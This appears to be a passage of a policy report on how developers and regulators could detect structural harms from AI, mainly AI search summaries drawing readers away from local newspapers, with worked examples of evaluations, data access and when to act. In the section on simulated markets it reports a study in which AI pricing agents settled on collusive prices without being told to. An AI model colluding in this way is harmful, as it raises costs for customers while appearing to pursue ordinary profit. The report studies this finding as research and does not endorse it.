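| It was not possible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, given Craigslist | Probably |
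| It is felt immediately, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | No, if new funding could restore coverage | No, if firms could resume training |

Such strict criteria make sense because OpenAI uses the framework to help decide whether to release a model at all, and it wants the worst dangers to get enough attention. Few people would want it to withhold a useful model because some newspapers might cut staff in three years. The only problem is that a reader may take a model's approval under the framework as evidence that it has no serious economic effects, even though nobody has tested for them.

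OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggesting that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. OpenAI is now changing the framework again, this time for security reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite came after a model approached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

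Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. As the first section explained, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan explicitly excludes structural risks.

Anthropic accepts part of the argument that risk depends on the whole market. Its earlier policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. Its current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because a careful developer that paused alone might only let less careful ones set the pace. Search companies face the same problem with their summaries.

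Both companies also have thresholds for the automation of AI research that are based on real outcomes. OpenAI's most serious level has two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging indicator is several months in which new generations of models arrive five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold can be met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. An alternative version would require models to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

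Deciding whether automation caused the doubling requires estimating what would have happened without it and how much of the change to attribute to it, as in a study of newspapers. Developers can attempt this for AI research because they employ the researchers and hold the records. To set a similar threshold for local news, they would need revenue and staffing data from thousands of publishers.

### Ways to get closer to the harm

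Several kinds of test go further than a standard evaluation. They reach different links in the causal chain, and different organisations control the data.

| Approach | Link it reaches | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in layers | All of them in principle, but mostly the model and its users so far | Developers at first; publishers and public bodies for later links |
| Tests on occupational tasks | Whether AI could replace some of the staff | Whoever writes the tests, often a developer |
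| Published usage data | What users do inside the product | Developers |
| Simulated markets | Any link, if the assumptions about behaviour are right | Researchers, who still need real data to check the results |
| The product tested with a holdout group | Clicks, and possibly revenue | Search companies; publishers for revenue |

### Layers from model to society

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the model's capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its effects on wider systems such as the economy. For AI answers, that would mean checking whether an AI summary of a newspaper story about the town council is accurate, whether people who read the summary still visit the newspaper, and whether the town still has a reporter. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations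 covered only capabilities.

Later programmes have moved towards the middle layer. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST launched ARIA, which combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field tests with ordinary users. Field tests can reveal problems that appear only when people use an application, but a few hundred testers are too few to affect the market that pays for local news, so these tests can't detect harm to it.

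The layers are useful mainly for identifying what a developer has not examined. Measuring the last layer still requires studies like the one on Craigslist. A developer can't infer its result from the earlier layers, since an effect found in one layer may not carry through to the next. And because the last layer can be observed only after release, a developer can't use it to decide whether to launch.

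### Occupational tasks as a forecast

The best-known test of AI on paid work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When the test came out, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. Newer models have scored considerably higher.

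Journalists are among the 44 occupations. A high score on their tasks might encourage an owner to replace reporters with AI, but it doesn't show whether AI is reducing staffing indirectly by drawing readers away. Tasks that professionals can assign and grade as files also leave out much of a council reporter's work, such as attending meetings.

Even on the direct path, a score has to pass through several decisions before it affects anyone's job. Suppose AI can do half the work in two occupations. In one, firms that employ 60% of the staff adopt it and use 80% of the time saved to reduce hiring. In the other, where the law requires a person to sign off each document, firms with 10% of the staff adopt it and use half of the time saved in this way. The demand for labour falls by very different amounts:

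0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%

Cheaper work could also attract more customers and offset the fall. Evidence from real hiring is mixed, as this would suggest, with a clear gap in the American payroll data but little sign of one in Canada's labour survey. Both studies used exposure ratings instead of test results, but the same obstacles would apply to a good test score. Such a score is not a forecast of job losses, though it can help researchers choose occupations to watch.

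Repeating the tests on each new model could strengthen those comparisons, because scores change with each model while exposure ratings usually stay fixed. Suppose a new model raises the score on paralegals' tasks from 30% to 70% but barely changes the score on bookkeepers' tasks. If AI affects hiring, hiring of paralegals should slow relative to hiring of bookkeepers in the months after that release. A rise in interest rates is much less likely to repeatedly slow hiring in whichever occupation the latest model has just learned to handle. Researchers would have to publish their predictions in advance, so that they couldn't choose the occupations after seeing the hiring data.

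### What developers' usage data show

Usage data show what people do with AI. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025) matched more than four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to a government list of occupational tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. In 43% of use, people handed work over to the AI rather than getting help with it, and the payroll study drew on this distinction.

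The data closest to the newspaper example come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, while total use also grew fast. People were therefore asking ChatGPT many more questions that they might once have typed into a search engine.

It is still unknown how many visits newspapers lost because of this. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the swimming pool might otherwise have visited the newspaper's website, asked a neighbour or not bothered, and usage data don't show which. The data are much more useful when researchers can combine them with outside records, such as a newspaper's traffic in the same region. Neither company publishes a regional breakdown of questions that local newspapers could answer.

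Developers also choose the categories and decide when to publish. Independent researchers cannot reclassify the conversations, for good privacy reasons, and each company sees only its own users. If people switch chatbots, the first company's data could show a decline in a kind of work that AI is doing more of overall. Companies could solve part of this by using common categories and publishing regularly, without releasing private conversations.

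### Simulated markets

A simulation of interacting agents can reveal effects that no test of a single model would. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. An evaluator looking at one agent would have seen only a seller trying to make a profit. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

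*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which AI agents shop for customers and sell for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over good ones. If real shopping agents did the same, businesses would have an incentive to spend on speed instead of quality. Developers could look for this structural harm before release, because the agents' own behaviour causes it.

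Newspapers are harder to simulate, since the outcome depends on editors, owners and advertisers. A researcher could write a program in which search answers reduce visits and newspapers respond by cutting staff, but the results would depend on the assumed response. Craigslist provides a way to check. Newspapers that relied on classified ads lost about 14% of their listed jobs relative to other papers. If a simulation had spread that cut evenly, it would have gone wrong in both of these departments:

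| | Average editors per paper | Loss if cuts were even | Loss found after Craigslist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Sport | 1.01 | 0.14 | No significant change |

The simulation would have predicted total staff correctly but underestimated the loss of political coverage by about 40%. Before anyone relies on a simulated news market, its designers should test it on the newspapers of 2000 by introducing free classified ads and checking whether it reproduces what happened next. If it fails, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a newer shock, though passing would not prove that editors respond to AI answers in the same way.

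### Testing the product instead of the model

The table of four products suggests a more direct approach, which is to test each product in the form people will use, with a randomly chosen holdout group that does not get it. Agarwal and Sen did this from outside Google, and the first phase took two weeks, well within the 20 business days that the Code suggests for a model evaluation. Lack of time is therefore not a good reason to leave out the effect on clicks, although the test needs real users and so can only follow at least a small launch.

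Measuring the effect on publishers' revenue takes more cooperation, because a search company knows which users saw a summary and where they clicked, but only the publisher knows what each visit earned. Measuring later steps in the causal chain would require the planned regional releases described earlier.

A search company that has signed the Code could reasonably count a holdout as part of its monitoring under Measure 3.5, because the measure covers a developer's own products and mentions effects. Nothing clearly requires the company to do this or to publish the result. An outside team can repeat the browser-extension experiment without the company's permission, but only with desktop users who agree to install the extension.

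A company could also use such a test to measure how much of the harm depends on the model. It would randomly assign users an older or a newer model, with the summary either at the top of the page or below the ordinary results. Suppose users click 0.60 times per search with either model when the summary is lower down. When it is at the top, they click 0.38 times with the older model and 0.36 times with the newer one. Moving the summary to the top would then reduce clicks about ten times as much as changing the model, and a better model evaluation would hardly help detect the harm.

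If the newer model instead reduced clicks at the top from 0.38 to 0.20, evaluators could look for a cause in its answers, which perhaps settle the question completely more often. They could score each new model on how often its answers do this before release, then check against holdout groups whether higher scores go with fewer clicks. After several launches, the score might give publishers a few weeks' warning of a fall in traffic. Evaluators would need to recalibrate it whenever the company moved the summaries or began showing them on other kinds of search.

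## Who should monitor, and when to act on incomplete evidence

In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta refused to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. He had found in 2024 that Google illegally monopolised search, in a separate case from the one about advertising technology, and was now deciding what the company had to change. He accepted that publishers faced new problems but wrote, in a passage Radsch quotes, that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

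Neither side had called any publishers to testify. The News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, complained that publishers still had to let Google's AI use their work to stay in its search results. The first draft on the browser-extension experiment with AI Overviews came out in April 2026, seven months too late.

The court could have had some evidence without waiting for an experiment. A publisher could have submitted its traffic records and explained why Google's existing opt-outs were of no use to it. The experiment would have shown more convincingly that Overviews reduce clicks. But a court choosing a remedy also needs evidence about whether the remedy would work, and the experiment would not have shown how many clicks a publisher would recover by opting out.

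The market has also changed since the ruling. The opinion, reproduced in part in *Antitrust Fall 2025* (Picker, 2025), sets a six-year term for the judgment. Within nine months of the judgment, Google had announced that it was combining AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience.

### A British order without a finding of guilt

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which means that the company has substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA did not have to prove that Google had broken the law, and it notes that the status does not imply anti-competitive conduct. The status allows the CMA to impose proportionate rules on the company's conduct.

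On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed one on behalf of publishers. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google has to:

- let publishers withhold their content from AI features in search and from the training of Google's models, without ranking them lower in the ordinary results
- give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in those features
- attribute that content clearly and link to it.

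Most of the requirement was due to take effect in early December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

The CMA acknowledged that the benefits were hard to quantify precisely, but judged that they could be very large. Google objected that the estimates overstated how much of publishers' traffic comes from search. The CMA decided not to collect more evidence on this because it thought the benefits it had omitted were larger than any overestimate. This argument is weak by itself, since nobody had measured the omitted benefits either. The decision is easier to defend on cost, because Google was already building an opt-out. The order therefore probably added little to Google's expenses, and modest benefits would be enough to justify it.

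The CMA also rejected a harsher remedy that many publishers wanted, which was to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, gathers material for both. With two crawlers, a publisher could block one and admit the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more.

Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out* reports that the CMA has also postponed a rule on fair payment for at least 12 months. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to a House of Lords committee in July that the CMA would monitor what publishers earn and could start work on payment for content if the opt-out did not secure a fair exchange.

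To check whether the requirement works, the CMA plans to track how many publishers use the controls, how their clicks and referrals change, and whether they reach deals with Google. It expects better web content to be one of the benefits, but none of the outcomes it names concerns reporters or coverage. It could therefore miss a newspaper that keeps its traffic and signs a deal but stops sending reporters to council meetings.

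### Open cases in Europe, Brazil and India

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and whether privileged access to their content gives it an advantage over rival AI developers. DW reports that the inquiry also covers whether publishers are paid enough.

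In February 2026 the European Publishers Council (2026) filed a formal complaint that Google was turning search from a service that refers readers to websites into an "answer engine" that replaces those sites. In October five French organisations also complained, describing their group as the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to come before the Commission. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement gave no traffic figures. They have not published the complaint itself. The Commission's investigation was still open at the end of October and could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

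The Commission also has powers under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. In July 2026 it used them to fine Google €460 million over its search results. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the finding did not cover AI Overviews, but the Commission took note of Google's proposals for applying the same principles to them (European Commission, 2026).

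National competition authorities are also involved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press association asked the country's competition authority in August to force Google to pay for AI Overviews. In November, Radsch listed the Brazilian and Indian competition authorities among those still examining how Google's AI search affects publishers. Brazil's inquiry concerns what Google pays publishers.

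### When opting out helps

On the day of the British order, Google announced that it would offer an opt-out worldwide. The Commission then spent the summer asking publishers whether they would use it, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). A publisher that opts out may disappear from the part of the page that people see first.

Suppose five newspapers report that a town's swimming pool is closing. Each would get 100 visits from search if Google showed no AI summary, but gets 60 with one, including about 5 through links in the summary. If one newspaper opts out, Google can write the same summary from the other four. That newspaper still loses the readers who are satisfied with the summary, and also loses its 5 visits from the links, leaving it with 55. The summary would disappear, and each newspaper would get its 100 visits back,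 only if all five opted out.

Davies argues that an opt-out would be ineffective because the harm comes from Google keeping traffic that would otherwise reach publishers. Radsch also expects little from a remedy that publishers have to use individually.

The argument is weaker for exclusive reporting. If only one newspaper sent a reporter to a council meeting and that newspaper opts out, Google has nothing else to summarise unless another site has rewritten the story. An opt-out might protect a local paper's council coverage better than a national paper's account of a speech that many outlets covered.

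Publishers have had little data on whether Google's AI features hurt them. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at Bauer Media, complains that publishers can't tell without separate click figures for those features. The figures Google now has to supply in Britain should help.

Controls for individual pages could help more, because a publisher could use them to run its own experiment. It could withhold a random half of its new stories from AI features and compare visits to the two halves. The publisher would learn how opting out affects its own traffic, which is the evidence Mehta's court lacked, but not what would happen if every publisher opted out together.

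### Who can compel the data

Regulators can learn only a limited amount from publishers' experiments because search companies hold most of the data on clicks. The bodies that might monitor structural harms differ widely in their power to demand data.

| Body | Whom it can compel | Most useful data | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Companies in its cases, and often others with relevant information | Clicks, referrals, contracts, internal tests | Effects on the public that are not about competition |
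| Regulators and approved researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Platform data relevant to risks in the EU | Publishers' income and staffing |
| Statistical agency | Businesses in its compulsory surveys | Revenue, jobs and hiring over many years | Clicks, and changes in small places |
| AI safety institute | Usually nobody | Model behaviour, by agreement with developers | Markets |

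Competition authorities can get the best access to data on what users click. In the UK, the CMA can demand information from Google and other companies, order a report from an outside expert and open an investigation. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also requires Google to file regular compliance reports, every six months in the first year. Google called this burdensome and thought an outside audit disproportionate, and the CMA dropped its plan for an initial independent audit. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study without accusing them of wrongdoing, but these studies can be slow. The FTC sent such orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff report came out in September 2024.

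The Digital Services Act fits the newspaper example well. It requires search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including negative effects on civic discourse and on media freedom and pluralism. These risks count whether or not an advanced AI model causes them, so the Digital Services Act fits better than the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies write their own assessments, but outside auditors check their compliance.

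The same law lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study these risks. A team could ask for monthly clicks to each local newspaper's site from searches with and without an AI Overview. The company can seek to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers can't order a search engine to run an experiment. The right of access covers only risks in the EU, so it would not help a study of towns in Ohio.

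Regulators can also give data useful for monitoring to the wrong people. The European Commission proposed that Google share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines (*Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data*, 2026). It issued the final rules in July, according to Fortune (2026). Those rivals can use the data to improve their results, but they have no reason to count how many visits a rural county's newspapers have lost.

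Statistical agencies observe later stages of the causal chain. Businesses in Britain and Canada must by law answer many official surveys, although the main monthly survey of American employers is largely voluntary. Agencies ask the same questions for decades, so their figures can provide the baseline that many studies lack. But their usual industry categories may be too broad, and a national sample may include only a few reporters from any one region.

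AI safety institutes have the least power to obtain this kind of data. They generally test models by agreement with developers, and no developer has to give them a search engine's referral figures. Their expertise would still help with the tests of AI answers described in the previous section.

No single body can follow the whole chain, so it is most practical to divide the work. A statistical agency could release regular figures on publishers' revenue and on the number of reporters in each county, while a competition authority or platform regulator could require search companies to supply referral figures in a common format. Researchers could then link the two sets of figures. Separating the monitor from the enforcer gives companies less reason to shade their answers, because nobody can use those answers to fine them. But confidentiality laws often stop an agency from sharing a single company's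 figures, which is a problem in small counties that may have only one newspaper, so researchers would probably have to work inside the agency's secure systems.

### The evidence dilemma

Better data would shorten the wait for proof, but authorities would still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

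An early-warning system does not remove the dilemma, because most sectors it watches will probably be healthy. Suppose a monitoring body follows 20 sectors, and AI is eroding something the public needs in 2 of them. The alarm catches 80% of real cases and goes off wrongly in 10% of the other sectors. On average it produces:

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 true alarms

18 × 0.10 = 1.8 false alarms

Only 1.6 of the 3.4 alarms, or 47%, are therefore true. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a sector is in trouble from 10% to 47%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 2%.

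The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many sectors are eroding, which nobody knows in practice. If 5 were eroding, about 73% of alarms would be true, but if 1 were, only 30% would be.

If the body checks each alarm with a second, equally accurate method, an average of 1.28 true cases and 0.18 false ones remain, so 88% of the confirmed alarms are true. But the body then misses 36% of the real cases instead of 20%. The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If a recession reduces both newspaper revenue and newspaper jobs, both tests may produce the same false alarm about AI.

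How likely a harm must be before acting depends on how burdensome the action is. A 47% chance of harm may be enough to justify sending a questionnaire but far too low to justify banning a product.

### What waiting costs

A measure is worth taking when:

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the measure

The cost has to include what users lose, such as the convenience of a quick answer.

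Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI answers will cost the residents of a region $1 million a year in lost scrutiny. A rule that moves those answers down the page would prevent 60% of that loss and cost $300,000 a year. A two-year study would settle whether the harm is real. The authority can wait for the result, or it can impose the rule now and drop it if the study finds no harm.

If the region's newspapers would restore their coverage as soon as the rule came in, waiting would put only two years of scrutiny at risk. Acting now would cost $600,000 and prevent an expected loss of $480,000 (0.4 × $2 million × 0.6), so the authority should wait.

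Now suppose that, if the harm is real, the newspapers will close within those two years and not reopen. A rule adopted after the study would save nothing, so the loss at stake over ten years is $10 million. Acting now prevents an expected $2.4 million of it. The rule costs $600,000 for the first two years, and there is a 40% chance that the authority will need to keep it for another eight, at a further $2.4 million. The expected cost is therefore $1.56 million, which is less than the expected benefit, so the authority should act.

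| Situation | Expected loss prevented by acting now | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers recover when the rule arrives | $0.48 million | $0.6 million | Wait |
| Newspapers close for good, and the authority can drop the rule | $2.4 million | $1.56 million | Act |
| Newspapers close for good, and the authority cannot drop the rule | $2.4 million | $3 million | Wait |

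The last row shows why an authority should care whether it can undo its measure. Once publishers depend on a rule, they will lobby to keep it even if the study finds no harm. The rule then costs $300,000 a year for all ten years, and acting early is no longer worthwhile.

Few closures are as permanent as in the example, because a nonprofit newsroom might open a few years later. With the example's numbers, acting now is worthwhile if the region would otherwise go without a replacement for more than three years. Monitors should therefore record how many newspapers close and how long it takes for someone to resume their coverage.

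### The risks of acting early and late

Calls for early action often come from established firms that a new product threatens. Restricting Craigslist, for example, would probably have done more harm than good. A rule that made search companies pay publishers based on the publishers' past traffic would reward large chains, including those that had already laid off their reporters, and might give nothing to a newsletter that had just started covering a local council. It might also protect Google, because a small search engine could find the payments harder to afford.

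The advertising case ended in an order to open up Google's ad exchange, but only after many newspapers had shrunk or closed. If a court will not act without evidence, a company that holds the evidence gains from keeping it private, because that delays action. Forrest similarly argues that if publishers had to opt in rather than opt out, Google would have to persuade them that its AI features were good for them.

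An authority can weaken this incentive by changing what it assumes when data are missing. If a search company refuses to release the results of its own experiments, the authority could rely on the best outside estimate until the company does. The same rule should apply to publishers. A publishers' group seeking payment for lost traffic should have to give investigators its traffic figures, including those for sites that have gained visitors.

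### From data requests to permanent rules

Authorities have options between doing nothing and regulating permanently. They can begin with a response that would do little harm if the alarm is false, and require more evidence for each response that could do more harm.

| Response | Example | Evidence it should require | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Monthly referrals to each publisher; counts of local reporters | A plausible causal chain | At a review every few years |
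| Require a test | A random holdout group, or a release in stages by region | An early indicator has moved, and nobody yet knows why | When the company publishes the result |
| Reversible remedy | Opt-outs, summaries lower on the page, temporary grants for reporters | Causal evidence for an early link, and a real risk of closures | On a fixed date, unless the authority renews it |
| Permanent rule | Compulsory payment, separate crawlers | Causal evidence of lost coverage or public harm, and evidence that the remedy works and milder ones do not | Only by a new decision |

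Data collection should start before there is any sign of harm, to provide a baseline. The evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks already meets the standard for a reversible remedy, but the evidence on newspaper closures does not, because no study has yet linked closures to the summaries. A temporary grant to keep a reporter at council meetings may be better than a restriction on search, because it protects the public benefit of that coverage without taking anything away from searchers.

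The Commission has shown that it can impose a temporary remedy quickly. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. The ban began on 15 January 2026, and on 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The order lasts while the investigation continues and aims to prevent "serious and irreparable harm", according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*.

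A similar interim order against AI Overviews would be difficult. The Commission could return WhatsApp to the arrangement in place five months earlier, but removing the summaries would take away a feature many Europeans now use every day. EU law also reserves interim orders for urgent cases of likely damage to competition. The closure of a town's only newspaper may harm its residents irreparably, but that harm alone would not justify an order.

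Britain is now at the stage of a reversible remedy, the opt-out for publishers, and the CMA may next have to consider compulsory payment. Evidence that publishers still lose clicks after opting out would show that the opt-out had failed, but not that payment would work. The CMA could learn more by comparing newspapers that already have licensing deals with AI companies to similar newspapers that don't. If the newspapers with deals keep no more reporters than the others, compulsory payment would move money from Google to newspaper owners without getting council meetings covered.
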